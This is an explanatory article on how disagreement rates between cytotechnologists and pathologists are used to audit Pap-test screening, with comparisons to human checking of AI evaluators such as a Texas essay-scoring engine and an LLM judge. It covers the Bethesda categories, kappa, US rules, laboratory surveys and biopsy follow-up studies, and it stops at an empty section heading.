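# Disagreement rates as an audit measure in cytology laboratories and for AI evaluators

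## How slides are screened in a cytology laboratory and what an AI evaluator does

Cervical cytology, which most people know as the Pap test, is the examination under a microscope of cells from the cervix, the lower end of the uterus, for changes that could turn into cancer. In the United States, a cytotechnologist, a trained screener whom recent sources also call a cytologist, examines each slide first. A pathologist, who is a physician, then examines the slides that the cytotechnologist passes on and signs the final report. Many laboratories track the disagreement rate, which is the share of jointly reviewed cases on which two readers give different verdicts, to judge how well a cytotechnologist screens. Companies and public agencies now use AI systems to grade, pass or flag large numbers of items, and people check part of the output, so they can calculate the same rate for these systems.

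### From the sample to the signed report

A clinician uses a small brush, broom or spatula to collect the cells during a pelvic examination, and usually rinses them into a tube of preservative liquid. According to Yale Medicine, a machine at the laboratory then puts the cells on a glass slide, and a stain makes them easier to tell apart.

The cytotechnologist looks over the slide alone. eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, the online text of the US federal rules on laboratory testing, sets a limit of 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work. Someone who screens 100 slides in an eight-hour day has a little under five minutes for each. In that time the cytotechnologist has to find any abnormal cells among a great many normal ones and judge what they are. A screener may overlook a lesion, or see it and put it in the wrong category. *Informatics applied to cytology* (Pantanowitz,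 Hornish and Goulart, 2008), a review of how laboratories use their computer records, reports that a second reading of negative slides mostly exposes failures to find the cells.

If the cytotechnologist finds nothing wrong, the laboratory normally issues the result without a pathologist seeing the slide, although the rules require laboratories to recheck at least a tenth of these negative cases. Most Pap tests are negative, so cytotechnologists working alone issue most of the results that patients receive. If the cytotechnologist finds abnormal cells, or merely reactive ones (cells altered by inflammation or repair), a pathologist must confirm the finding and sign the report.

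The pathologist makes the final decision, which depends on more than how the cells look. Clary, Davey and colleagues (2013), in *The Role of Monitoring Interpretive Rates, Concordance Between Cytotechnologist and Pathologist Interpretations*, reported on a national survey of quality practices and a consensus conference that the College of American Pathologists held on its results. They note that pathologists also weigh the patient's history and what their decision will lead to. A pathologist who is unsure may choose a milder category to spare a patient unnecessary treatment. Laboratories also expect pathologists to clear many of the slides that cytotechnologists pass on as possibly atypical. Some disagreement therefore means the system is working as intended, with a cautious first reader and a more selective second one.

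Before a report can go out, a typical laboratory computer system requires the cytotechnologist's initial diagnosis and, if the slide was referred to a pathologist, the pathologist's final diagnosis. Laboratories can therefore calculate a disagreement rate from records they already keep, without anyone reading extra slides, which explains much of the measure's appeal.

### The Bethesda categories

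Both readers choose from the same list of results, the Bethesda System, which runs from normal to cancer. Persistent infection with human papillomavirus (HPV) can lead to cervical cancer. In a colposcopy, a clinician examines the cervix through a magnifying instrument and usually takes a biopsy, a small sample of tissue. Pathologists grade abnormal tissue from a biopsy as cervical intraepithelial neoplasia (CIN) 1, 2 or 3. CIN 3 is the most severe grade and may become cancer.

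The table below combines patient explanations from the National Cancer Institute's *HPV and Pap Test Results* with risk estimates from Gage, Hunt and colleagues, in *Similar Risk Patterns after Cervical Screening in Two Large U.S. Populations*. They followed about 454,000 women in a New Mexico registry and 1.3 million at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a large health-care provider. The last column gives the chance of a biopsy finding of CIN 3 or worse within five years, first for New Mexico, then for California.

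| Category | What the reader saw | Usual next step | Five-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| NILM (negative) | No abnormal cells | Routine screening | 0.52% / 0.30% |
| ASC-US | Cells not quite normal, cause unclear | HPV test | 3.4% / 3.4% |
| LSIL | Low-grade changes, usually from HPV | Further testing | 6.5% / 5.4% |
| ASC-H | Cells that may be high-grade | Colposcopy | No estimate |
| HSIL | Moderately or severely abnormal cells | Colposcopy | 53.1% / 50.4% |
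| Carcinoma | Cancer cells | Biopsy, then tests for spread | No estimate |

A parallel set of categories covers glandular cells, which are rarer and harder to judge.

If the cytotechnologist chooses LSIL and the pathologist chooses ASC-US, they are one step apart. HSIL and ASC-H are also one step apart, and the patient goes to colposcopy with either result. Clary and colleagues contrast one-step disagreements with those of two or more steps, such as HSIL against negative, where one result leads to colposcopy and the other to a routine appointment years later. A change by the pathologist to a more serious category is an upgrade, and a change to a less serious one is a downgrade.

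Counting steps is a convenient but rough way to judge how serious a disagreement is, because the steps are not equal. The five-year risk less than doubles from ASC-US to LSIL, but rises at least eightfold from LSIL to HSIL. The step from negative to ASC-US adds only about three percentage points of risk, yet it moves the patient from routine screening to further tests.

The consequences of a one-step disagreement for the patient have also changed. Under the older American rules, each category had its own prescribed response. *Benchmarking CIN 3+ risk as the basis for incorporating HPV and pap* (Katki, Schiffman and colleagues, 2013) gives the five-year risk behind each response. LSIL carried a 5.2% risk and led to immediate colposcopy, while ASC-US carried a 2.6% risk and led to a return visit within 6 to 12 months. The current guidelines, published as *2019 ASCCP Risk-Based Management Consensus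 Guidelines for Abnormal Cervical Cancer Screening Tests* (Perkins, Guido and colleagues, 2020), instead recommend colposcopy whenever a patient's results and history together give a 4% or greater chance of finding CIN 3 or worse. The HPV result can matter more than the category. In the data of Gage and colleagues, ASC-US carried a risk of over 7% with a positive HPV test, higher than LSIL as a whole, and below 1% with a negative one. Whether a one-step disagreement changes a patient's care can therefore depend on the patient's HPV result and history.

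### Scoring a reader

Judging whether a reader was wrong requires a reference standard, which is a verdict treated as correct. In cytology the usual candidate is the biopsy, but Pantanowitz and colleagues caution that even an experienced colposcopist can miss the lesion, in which case the biopsy finds nothing and a correct positive Pap result looks wrong. Everyday monitoring uses the pathologist's verdict as the reference because it is already available.

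Suppose, with invented figures, that a cytotechnologist screens 1,000 slides and that a reference verdict exists for every one of them.

| | Reference: abnormal | Reference: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener: abnormal | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Screener: negative | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that truly have the condition, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of truly abnormal slides that the screener catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of truly negative slides that the screener passes, here 855 of 900, or 95%. The 20 abnormal slides in the lower row are false negatives. Laboratories usually divide them by all abnormal slides, which gives a false negative rate of 20%. Dividing them by all slides the screener passed gives 2.3%, which is the share of negative reports that are wrong.

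The University of Virginia's *Gyenocologic Pap Test Collection Procedure* describes the Pap test to clinicians as moderately sensitive and highly specific, with a false negative rate of at least 5%. The rate can be much higher. Clary and colleagues cite a clinical trial in which several laboratories had an adjusted sensitivity below 50% for CIN 2 or worse.

Base rates are harder to measure, since a laboratory sees only its own verdicts. Among American laboratories in 2006, the share of slides reported as LSIL ranged from 1.1% near the bottom to more than 7% near the top, and the share reported as HSIL ranged from 0.1% to 2%. Some of that spread comes from differences between patients and some from differences in how laboratories judge slides, but the rates alone are not enough to tell how much comes from each. The base rate of abnormal slides is also higher where samples are tested for HPV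 first and only the positive ones go on to cytology.

In the example, the screener and the reference agree on 80 + 855 = 935 slides, or 93.5%, and disagree on 6.5%. This agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds, because a screener who called every slide negative without looking would agree with the reference on 900 slides, or 90%, and would detect no disease.

Kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement that two readers would reach by chance if each kept to their usual proportion of abnormal verdicts:

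κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The screener calls 12.5% of slides abnormal, and 10% are abnormal by the reference. By chance, the two would agree on "abnormal" for 0.125 × 0.10 = 0.0125 of slides and on "negative" for 0.875 × 0.90 = 0.7875, so chance agreement is 0.80. Observed agreement is 0.935, so kappa is (0.935 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.675. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the screener who never looks scores.

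Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the base rate of abnormal slides. If only 2% of slides were abnormal, a screener with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a kappa of about 0.36.

A laboratory never has the whole table, because the pathologist sees the 125 slides in the upper row but few of the 875 in the lower one. In the upper row alone, the disagreement rate is 45 out of 125, or 36%, and every disagreement is a downgrade. This rate leaves out the 20 missed lesions. The same person's disagreement rate for the same work is therefore 6.5% or 36%, depending on which slides two people read.

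### AI evaluators

An AI evaluator is a deployed AI system that outputs a verdict on an item, such as a grade, a pass or a flag. An early example in cytology was the AutoPap system, which in 1998 became the first computer-assisted device approved by the US Food and Drug Administration for primary Pap screening. AutoPap photographed slides through high-speed video microscopes and ranked them by the probability that they held abnormal cells, according to CancerNetwork's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy*.

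Texas uses an AI evaluator to score school essays. The scoring engine was trained on 3,000 student responses that people had scored in two rounds, and its task is to give each response the score a person would have given. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 a year later. The engine scores every response first. At least 25% then go to human scorers, some of them because the engine had low confidence in its score. The Texas Education Agency uses the human scores to monitor the engine during scoring.

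In other cases a language model grades the answers of another AI system. Dropbox's *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* describes a judge model that scores each answer for accuracy, citations, clarity and formatting, and gives a written reason. An answer might get 4 for accuracy but 1 for citations because it cited a source the system had never received. Every few weeks, engineers label a sample by hand to see how often the judge agrees with them. They also review 5–10% manually for each release.

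As in the laboratory, a fast first reader handles everything, a slower human looks at part of it, and the two sets of verdicts are stored together in a database. The part that the human sees varies. A pathologist gets the slides that the first reader called abnormal, while a Texas scorer gets, among others, the essays that were hard for the engine to score. Disagreement on those essays should be high, and the Texas Education Agency's own technical study, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, treats the engine's poor performance on them as evidence that the routing works.

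The two settings can also differ in the number of first readers. A laboratory with several cytotechnologists can compare each with the others, and everyone who voted on the point at the College of American Pathologists' conference agreed that this was the most useful way to monitor them. A single AI evaluator may handle the entire volume, which leaves no other evaluators to compare it with. Any blind spot it has then affects every item, rather than one screener's share of the slides.

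People's habits of judgement shift one person at a time, and Clary and colleagues single out ASC-US as a category prone to "diagnostic drift". When the Dropbox judge diverged from the human labels, however, engineers changed its instructions or replaced the underlying model, so a different reader was in effect judging everything from then on. A judge can also become less reliable without an update. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* warns that a judge's score is only a stand-in for what users experience, and that the link between the two can drift.

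A pathologist has more medical training than a cytotechnologist and is responsible for the report, so a laboratory has some reason to presume that the pathologist is right. That presumption is much weaker for a person checking an AI evaluator, and this is the hardest difference between the two settings. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* (2024), a leaflet from a support centre for Texas schools, reports that the automated scoring engine matched human scorers exactly at least as often as human scorers matched each other. The engine may still not grade better than people, since it learned to imitate human scores and may have picked up their faults. But when it differs from a person, we can't presume that the engine is wrong, and other evaluators may well be more accurate than the people who check them.

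A disagreement rate always describes two readers and the cases they both saw. The people who collect it, in a laboratory or at a software company, mostly want to know about one of those readers. What can they learn about that reader from the rate?

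## How laboratories count and grade disagreements

The meaning of a cytotechnologist's disagreement rate depends first on what the laboratory counts as a disagreement. American law requires laboratories to compare cytotechnologists' readings with pathologists', but lets laboratories decide almost everything about how to count disagreements.

### What the rules require

The federal rules, issued under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), address the comparison in two places. Under the paragraph on detecting errors (eCFR), a laboratory must evaluate each person's case reviews against its overall statistics, document any discrepancies and the reasons for them, and take corrective action where appropriate. A discrepancy here is a gap between one person's figures and the laboratory's, rather than a difference of opinion about a slide. If one cytotechnologist calls 9%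 of slides abnormal and the laboratory as a whole calls 5%, the laboratory must record the reason for the gap.

Federal law covers the comparison of two readers on the same slide in a separate paragraph on workload, where its narrow purpose is to help decide how many slides a person may screen in a day. The pathologist, whom the rules call the technical supervisor, must set a daily maximum for each cytotechnologist and reassess it at least every six months, using a recheck of negative slides and a comparison of the cytotechnologist's verdicts with the pathologist's. The comparison covers reactive and abnormal Pap slides and every slide from other specimens, such as urine.

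The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees laboratories, gives its inspectors guidance in *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix C* (2024). The guidance does not allow a single workload limit for the whole laboratory. Inspectors ask how the pathologist gives each screener feedback and how screeners can discuss "instances of misdiagnosis", a phrase that assumes the pathologist was right. They have no formula for the disagreement rate and no maximum for it.

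States can add their own rules. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) sets out the state's current standards beside a proposed revision. In both versions, each laboratory's director decides what counts as a discrepancy. The current standards also let a director raise a screener's limit from 80 Pap slides a day to as many as 96, based partly on documented accuracy. The revision would drop that provision and raise the general limit to 100.

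The College of American Pathologists inspects and accredits laboratories against its own checklist. *Two new checklist questions, changes to others* (Henry and Howell, 2010) gives the wording of two items. CYP.07655 requires a documented system for comparing each screener's performance with the whole laboratory's statistics. CYP.08575 covers workload limits and requires a comparison of the cytotechnologist's interpretation with the final diagnosis on abnormal Pap tests. For other specimens, the laboratory may choose how to compare. According to Clary and colleagues, a third item, CYP.07660, requires a record of each person's diagnostic discrepancies and any corrective action.

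The 2010 wording of CYP.08575 did not list reactive slides, although the federal rule covers them. The Bethesda System classes reactive slides as negative, so reviewing them is one of the pathologist's few chances to notice that a cytotechnologist has called an abnormal slide negative. A laboratory that leaves them out of its comparison will find fewer upgrades.

Some laboratories have not met even these loose requirements. CAP Today's *Top eight deficiencies in workload reporting* (2010), which draws on Robert Bredt's experience of inspections, includes skipped six-month evaluations and the lack of a documented method for them.

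### What laboratories track

The survey for the College's conference went to every American laboratory that took part in proficiency testing for Pap tests, and more than 540 replied. Of those that answered the relevant questions, 73.3% tracked how often a pathologist upgraded each cytotechnologist's verdicts, and 62.5% tracked downgrades. The table shows which changes these laboratories recorded, as reported by Clary and colleagues. Its percentages are of the 381 laboratories that specified their upgrades and the 320 that specified their downgrades.

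| The two categories | Track the upgrade | Track the downgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Negative and HSIL or worse | 96.6% | 96.3% |
| Negative and LSIL | 97.9% | 94.4% |
| Negative and ASC-H | 81.9% | 80.6% |
| Negative and ASC-US | 74.8% | 72.5% |
| ASC-US and HSIL or worse | 83.2% | 85.6% |
| LSIL and HSIL or worse | 65.9% | 64.4% |
| ASC-H and HSIL or worse | 57.0% | 60.6% |
| ASC-US and LSIL | 56.7% | 59.1% |
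| ASC-US and ASC-H | 47.0% | 49.4% |

Nearly all of these laboratories recorded changes between negative and a definite lesion, while far fewer recorded changes between neighbouring abnormal categories. This priority is sensible on the whole, but about a third of the laboratories did not record changes between LSIL and HSIL, even though HSIL carries a much higher risk.

The two columns are also nearly the same, because laboratories that tracked downgrades chose much the same pairs of categories as those that tracked upgrades, even though the two kinds of change indicate different things about a screener's performance.

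Most laboratories now seem to record some kind of disagreement rate. *Practice Patterns Regarding Quality Assurance Measures in Gynecologic Cytology* (Goyal, Davey and colleagues, 2025) found that 399 of 451 laboratories (88.5%) recorded a discrepancy rate to assess their cytologists. We can't read this as a rise from 73.3%, because the newer questionnaire went to laboratories in one of the College's education programmes in 2022, and the figure covers discrepancies in general, not just upgrades. Goyal and colleagues also note that many quality measures in the field lack a clear definition. Two laboratories that both record "the discrepancy rate" may be counting different things.

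### Why upgrades and downgrades mean different things

Some negative slides go to a pathologist because they show, for example, reactive changes, signs of herpes infection or, in older women, cells from the lining of the uterus. In the survey by Goyal and colleagues, 85.3% of laboratories required a pathologist to review Pap tests for reasons other than reactive or abnormal cells. Laboratories have good reason to look at every negative slide that a pathologist upgrades, because each is a near miss in which the patient would have received a negative report without the pathologist's review.

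Most downgrades are much less worrying, since a cautious first reader and a more selective second one are bound to produce them. If a cytotechnologist calls a slide ASC-US and the pathologist calls it negative, the main drawback is the time the pathologist spends on it. Even a downgrade from HSIL to ASC-H may reflect only the pathologist's caution about treatment. A downgrade from HSIL to negative is more worrying, since caution on either side can hardly explain such a large difference.

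A very low downgrade rate can be a bad sign. A cytotechnologist may have few downgrades because of excellent judgement, or because they call doubtful slides negative and the pathologist never sees them. A cytotechnologist with this habit would look just as good in the records but would miss more disease. A laboratory that criticised its staff for every downgrade would encourage this habit.

### Which disagreements are significant?

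At the College's 2011 conference, participants voted on which upgrades laboratories should track. None of the four definitions offered won more than 29% of the vote. The narrowest covered only changes from negative to LSIL or worse, and the widest covered any change from negative to abnormal, as well as changes from LSIL or ASC-H to HSIL. The organisers then held a vote on a revised statement that laboratories should track upgrades and define them for themselves, and 79.7% accepted it. Clary and colleagues state that there was no consensus on what makes a discrepancy significant.

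On downgrades, 65.2% wanted to track only changes from LSIL or HSIL to negative, just short of the 70% the organisers required for "agreement". The choice of definition greatly affects the result. In an invented example, a pathologist reviews 200 of a cytotechnologist's slides and makes 44 downgrades: 30 from ASC-US to negative, 2 from LSIL to negative, 8 from LSIL to ASC-US and 4 from HSIL to ASC-H. The table applies the conference options to these slides.

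| Downgrades the laboratory tracks | Votes | Slides counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSIL or HSIL to negative | 65.2% | 2 | 1% |
| Any abnormal category to negative | 10.1% | 32 | 16% |
| The same, plus HSIL to ASC-H or LSIL | 14.5% | 36 | 18% |
| None | 10.1% | – | – |

A laboratory that counted every downgrade would report a disagreement rate of 22%. The cytotechnologist's work is the same in every row, and only the definition of disagreement changes. A published rate therefore means little without its definition, and a laboratory that changes its definition can't compare its new figures with its old ones.

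Most downgrades counted under the wider definitions are the harmless kind. About a quarter of the conference participants wanted to track changes from ASC-US to negative, but 72.5% of the surveyed laboratories that specified their downgrades already did.

### How the final verdict comes about

A disagreement rate also depends on what happens between the two readings and the signed report. In 68.5% of the laboratories that Clary and colleagues surveyed, the pathologist's verdict most commonly stood without further action when the readers were one step apart. When they were two or more steps apart, it most commonly stood in 33.7% of laboratories. In another 32.2%, the pathologist usually reviewed the slide with the original cytotechnologist, and in 24.7% a second pathologist usually looked at it. Only about half of the laboratories had a written policy for these larger disagreements, and a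 quarter had one for one-step disagreements.

Discussing a slide before sign-out is good for patients, but it can keep disagreements out of the count. Suppose a cytotechnologist calls a slide HSIL, the pathologist at first thinks it is negative, and after they discuss it at the microscope the pathologist signs it out as HSIL. If the laboratory compares the cytotechnologist's verdict with the final diagnosis, as the College's checklist requires, it records agreement. A laboratory where staff often discuss slides may therefore report a lower disagreement rate than one where they don't, even if the readers and slides are the same.

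The cytotechnologist's verdict may not be independent either. In a smaller follow-up survey, 37 of 61 cytotechnologists said they sought another opinion on certain kinds of slide before passing them on, most often slides with atypical glandular cells. Of 62 pathologists, 37 said they sought another opinion before some downgrades, and 29 of these did so before downgrading HSIL. To measure how two individuals differ, a laboratory would have to record each person's opinion before they consulted anyone.

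At the conference, 62.5% strongly agreed that a third person should review disagreements of two or more steps when possible, and 29.2% agreed with reservations. This is difficult in a laboratory with one cytotechnologist and one pathologist. Staff in small laboratories can examine the slide together through a microscope with several eyepieces, wait for a later biopsy, or send the slide to an outside consultant.

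### Putting a number on severity

A laboratory can count every change in diagnosis and grade each one by size. *Discrepancy analysis, communication, and feedback for cytotechnologist quality improvement of nongynecologic cytopathology* (Whigham, Ilario and colleagues, 2006) describes such a system for specimens other than Pap tests. The laboratory gave each diagnosis a number and subtracted one reader's number from the other's. A difference of less than 2.0 in either direction was a minor discrepancy, and a difference of 2.0 or more was major.

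On an illustrative scale, negative is 0, atypical is 1, suspicious is 2 and malignant is 3, and the difference is the pathologist's value minus the cytotechnologist's. If the cytotechnologist calls a specimen atypical and the pathologist calls it suspicious, the difference is +1, a minor upgrade. If the cytotechnologist calls it malignant and the pathologist calls it atypical, the difference is −2, a major downgrade.

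Each day the laboratory's computer listed all the cases on which the two readers differed, and a supervisor reviewed them. Over six months, the readers agreed on more than 80% of cases in every month. Minor discrepancies made up between 11.09% and 15.44% of cases a month, and major ones between 1.40% and 3.56%. The highest monthly rate of major discrepancies was about two and a half times the lowest, but whether that difference is meaningful depends partly on how many cases the laboratory handles. The supervisor went through the slides with major discrepancies in sessions with the cytotechnologists, and used each person's figures in counselling.

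Whigham and colleagues also plotted how often each size of difference occurred. The result was close to a bell curve, and they kept it as a baseline for comparison when staff or working practices changed. The curve is more informative than a single disagreement rate. Suppose two cytotechnologists each disagree with the pathologist on 15% of cases. The first one's differences fall evenly on both sides of zero, so that person is inconsistent but has no particular leaning, and may need practice with difficult specimens. The second one's differences are nearly all −1, so that person regularly chooses a more serious category than the pathologist does, and may only need to move a threshold.

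The weak point of any such scale is the values assigned to its categories. Someone has to decide whether the distance from atypical to suspicious equals the distance from suspicious to malignant, and this decision determines which cases count as major. For Pap tests, evenly spaced values would have the same flaw as counting Bethesda steps, and risk-based values would have to change with the patient's HPV result.

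The agreement rate of over 80% includes the easy negative specimens, so it is not a target for Pap tests either. Agreement is bound to be lower on the Pap slides that reach a pathologist.

### Comparing individual cytotechnologists

In one laboratory, nine cytotechnologists screened 10,453 Pap tests over a year and referred 993 of them (9.5%) to a single pathologist. The pathologist agreed with them on 65.5% of the referred slides. The roughly 340 disagreements were about a third of the referred slides but only 3.3% of all the slides screened.

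The laboratory then calculated each cytotechnologist's percentage agreement and kappa with the pathologist. Five had good agreement and three had moderately good agreement. The ninth had poor agreement, which was a surprise because colleagues thought well of that person's work. Neither years of experience nor the share of working hours spent on cytology explained the differences. The laboratory also counted the ink dots that cytotechnologists put on slides to mark suspicious cells, in case many dots were a sign of poor judgement. The number of dots did not correlate with agreement, and many dots may only mean that the screener lacked confidence.

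This is probably the best argument for keeping the record. Without it, the laboratory would have kept relying on an impression that its own figures contradicted. But it is a single case, and the nine people averaged only about 110 referred slides each. Using one pathologist kept differences between pathologists out of the comparison, but also meant the figures measured how closely each cytotechnologist matched that pathologist's habits. The ninth person's poor agreement was a reason to look closely at their slides, but it did not by itself show that they missed more disease than the others.

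### The abnormal rate and the ASC:SIL ratio

Low sensitivity is the failure laboratories most want to detect, but they can't see it directly in the referred slides. They therefore also watch two simpler figures calculated from a cytotechnologist's verdicts alone. The abnormal rate is the share of slides that the cytotechnologist calls abnormal. The ASC:SIL ratio is the number of slides in the uncertain category ASC-US (some authors add ASC-H) divided by the number in the two definite categories, LSIL and HSIL. A cytotechnologist with 60 ASC-US slides, 25 LSIL and 5 HSIL has a ratio of 60 / 30 = 2.

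In the College's survey, 80.3% of laboratories tracked the ratio for the laboratory as a whole and 61.4% tracked it for each cytotechnologist. More respondents called it "very useful" than any other rate of this kind. Roberson and Tabbara (2022) report that the College requires laboratories to address outliers in the ratio.

Clary and colleagues cite work by Renshaw, Deschênes and Auger, who found that cytotechnologists with a ratio below 1.5 had significantly lower sensitivity on average than those with a ratio above 3.0. Those who use the uncertain category freely seem to be catching more lesions rather than being indecisive, and their pathologists presumably downgrade more of their slides. This fits the suspicion that a low downgrade rate can hide missed lesions.

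*Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (2009) tested both figures more rigorously on 51,792 routine slides from the McGill University Health Center in Montreal. One cytotechnologist looked at each slide quickly, usually for 45 to 90 seconds, and a different one then screened it fully without knowing the first result. A pathologist made the final diagnosis whenever either found something. The quick look also misses lesions, so the researchers corrected full screening's miss rate for the quick look's sensitivity. For instance, if the quick look catches half of all abnormal slides and full screening appears to miss 6%, the corrected miss rate is 6% / 0.5 = 12%, and the sensitivity of full screening is 88%.

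By this method, individual cytotechnologists had sensitivities between 64% and 100%. The laboratory's overall sensitivity was 85% in the first eight months and 88% in the next eight. The researchers also selected 11 cytotechnologists from the second period whose combined sensitivity was 95%. The table shows the correlation between each figure and individual sensitivity in the three groups, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

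| | Sensitivity 85% (11 people) | Sensitivity 88% (15 people) | Sensitivity 95% (11 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal rate | 0.83 | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| ASC rate | 0.84 | 0.54 | −0.02 |
| ASC:SIL ratio | 0.67 | 0.64 | −0.01 |

The figures tracked sensitivity when the laboratory was missing a lot, but not when it was missing little. The researchers argue that a good laboratory makes too few mistakes to move the rates much, so differences in personal style obscure their effect. Part of the drop in the last column comes from choosing people with high sensitivity for the group, which leaves little variation to track. The groups are also very small. With 11 people, a correlation of 0.67 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9.

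The researchers also looked for cut-offs that a supervisor could use. In the first eight months, an abnormal rate of 2.3% perfectly separated the people whose sensitivity was at least 85% from the rest. In the next eight months, the best cut-off was 2.7%. The best cut-off for the ASC:SIL ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.0, so a supervisor who kept using the first one would have had the wrong cut-off in the second period. The researchers counted all abnormal slides equally when calculating sensitivity, because there were too few LSIL and HSIL slides to analyse separately. A person who missed a few HSIL slides could therefore have the same sensitivity as one who missed a few ASC-US slides.

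Both figures also depend on the patients. Henry, writing about the College's national benchmarks, warns that such rates will differ markedly among women screened with an HPV test first.

The abnormal rate and the ASC:SIL ratio have been compared with measured sensitivity, but there is less evidence on the disagreement rate itself. Clary and colleagues acknowledge a "dearth of literature" on monitoring agreement between cytotechnologists and pathologists before the report goes out, and the conference's recommendations rest largely on expert opinion.

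## Who turns out to be right when screener and pathologist disagree

A laboratory that judges cytotechnologists by the disagreement rate assumes that the pathologist's verdict is usually better. This is reasonable, because the pathologist has more medical training and reads the slide after the cytotechnologist has marked the suspicious cells. But cytotechnologists see far more normal slides than pathologists do, so they may well have more practice at telling normal cells from abnormal ones.

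National tests show little difference between cytotechnologists and the pathologists who work with them. Everyone in the United States who reads Pap tests must pass a yearly examination of ten slides. In 2005, 7% of cytotechnologists failed at the first attempt, compared with 10% of pathologists who work with a cytotechnologist and 33% of pathologists who work without one, according to CMS's *Cytology Proficiency Test Results*. In 2025, the rates were 3%, 3% and 16%, according to CMS's *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics*, though only 183 people were in the last group. The results of pathologists who work with a cytotechnologist aren't entirely their own, because they may see a cytotechnologist's marks and answers during the examination, as Crothers, Booth and colleagues (2014) explain in *False-Positive Papanicolaou (PAP) Test Rates in the College of American Pathologists*.

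Crothers and colleagues also counted how often people called a negative slide HSIL or cancer, using about 420,000 responses to slides with an established diagnosis. On practice slides between 2000 and 2005, pathologists made this mistake slightly more often than cytotechnologists (1.2% against 0.9%). Over the next six years, when people could lose their right to read Pap tests because of their results, pathologists made it slightly less often (0.8% against 1.0%). However, most readers could agree on the answers for these slides, and slides on which a cytotechnologist and a pathologist disagree are presumably harder.

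### Checking disagreements against biopsies

Stelow, Skeate and colleagues (2003), in *Pap test discrepancies and follow-up histology*, called the assumption that the pathologist is right "unproven" and tested it. In their 2001 records, the cytotechnologist and pathologist disagreed on 795 of 63,376 Pap tests (1.25%). For 166 of the disputed tests, the researchers found tissue, such as a biopsy, from the following nine months, and judged which verdict was closer to the tissue diagnosis.

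| | Cases with tissue | Pathologist closer | Cytotechnologist closer | 95% confidence interval for the pathologist's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downgrades | 103 | 51 (49.5%) | 52 (50.5%) | 40–59% |
| Upgrades | 63 | 19 (30.2%) | 44 (69.8%) | 20–42% |

On downgrades, the pathologists did no better than chance, although the interval is consistent with a moderate advantage for either the pathologists or the screeners. On upgrades, the pathologists were closer to the correct result in less than a third of cases, and the top of the interval is below half.

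The upgrade result is more surprising, because laboratories have good reason to treat an upgrade from negative as a near miss. If the tissue diagnoses were correct, a laboratory that counted all 63 upgrades as cytotechnologist errors would have been wrong 44 times. The upgrades may still have been good for patients, because the pathologist's more serious verdict was the better one in the other 19 cases, and a laboratory might accept two or three unnecessary biopsies for each lesion it finds. A cautious pathologist can therefore serve patients well and still be a poor reference standard for scoring a cytotechnologist.

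### How biopsies can mislead

Four-fifths of the disagreements (629 of 795) had no tissue follow-up. The other 166 were not a random sample, because the pathologist's signed verdict strongly influences who has a biopsy. A woman whose slide the pathologist has downgraded to negative normally goes back to routine screening. If she has a biopsy anyway, her doctor probably had another reason to worry, such as an earlier abnormal test, so she is more likely to have a lesion than other women whose slides were downgraded.

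This can distort the result a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that pathologists downgrade 400 slides to negative and that 40 of the women have a lesion. If doctors biopsy half of the women with lesions and a tenth of the others, they take 20 + 36 = 56 biopsies. Assuming the biopsies are accurate, 36% show a lesion, although only 10% of the whole group has one. This selection would make cytotechnologists look better on downgrades than they are.

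Biopsies that miss the lesion make the less serious verdict look right. That verdict is the cytotechnologist's in an upgrade and the pathologist's in a downgrade. The table below shows the result of Stelow and colleagues recalculated for biopsies that find all, 80% or 60% of lesions. For simplicity, the recalculation assumes that biopsies never overstate a lesion and that each disagreement is only about whether a lesion is present.

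| Share of lesions that biopsies find | Pathologist right on upgrades | Pathologist right on downgrades |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 50% |
| 80% | 38% | 37% |
| 60% | 50% | 16% |

In the last row, for example, the 19 confirmed upgrades imply 19 / 0.6, or about 32, real lesions among the 63 upgrades. Missed lesions could explain some or all of the pathologists' poor result on upgrades, but not their result on downgrades, because correcting for missed lesions makes their record there worse.

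Biopsies do miss many lesions. Crothers (2018), answering a mailing-list question in CAP Today, puts the sensitivity of colposcopy at about 52% and says that this gold standard "is not gold at all". But a sensitivity that low doesn't fit the cases in Stelow's laboratory very well. Under the same simple assumptions, the pathologists would have been right on only 3 of the 103 downgrades, which is hard to believe.

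The time between the Pap test and the biopsy also matters. LSIL often disappears without treatment, while HSIL usually persists. Crothers (2013) reports that the College of American Pathologists recommends comparing tests done within six months of each other, and preferably within three to four, because the lesion may change in the meantime. Stelow and colleagues allowed nine months. If a lesion heals before the biopsy, the less serious verdict looks right, just as it does when the biopsy misses the lesion. If the lesion grows, the more serious verdict looks right.

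The tissue diagnosis is also a pathologist's reading. Stoler, Ronnett and colleagues tested it by having an expert panel re-read 6,272 cervical biopsies from New Mexico and comparing both sets of diagnoses with HPV results. Knowing the diagnosis in the Pap report can influence the person reading the biopsy. That diagnosis is the pathologist's rather than the cytotechnologist's, so this bias would tend to favour the pathologist.

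These problems leave the size of any difference between the two professions uncertain. On downgrades, selection probably helped the cytotechnologists, while missed lesions helped the pathologists. The study also covers only one laboratory in one year. But it does not show that the pathologist is right in the great majority of disagreements, which would have to be true for a laboratory to count every disagreement as the cytotechnologist's mistake.

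### What HPV results can settle

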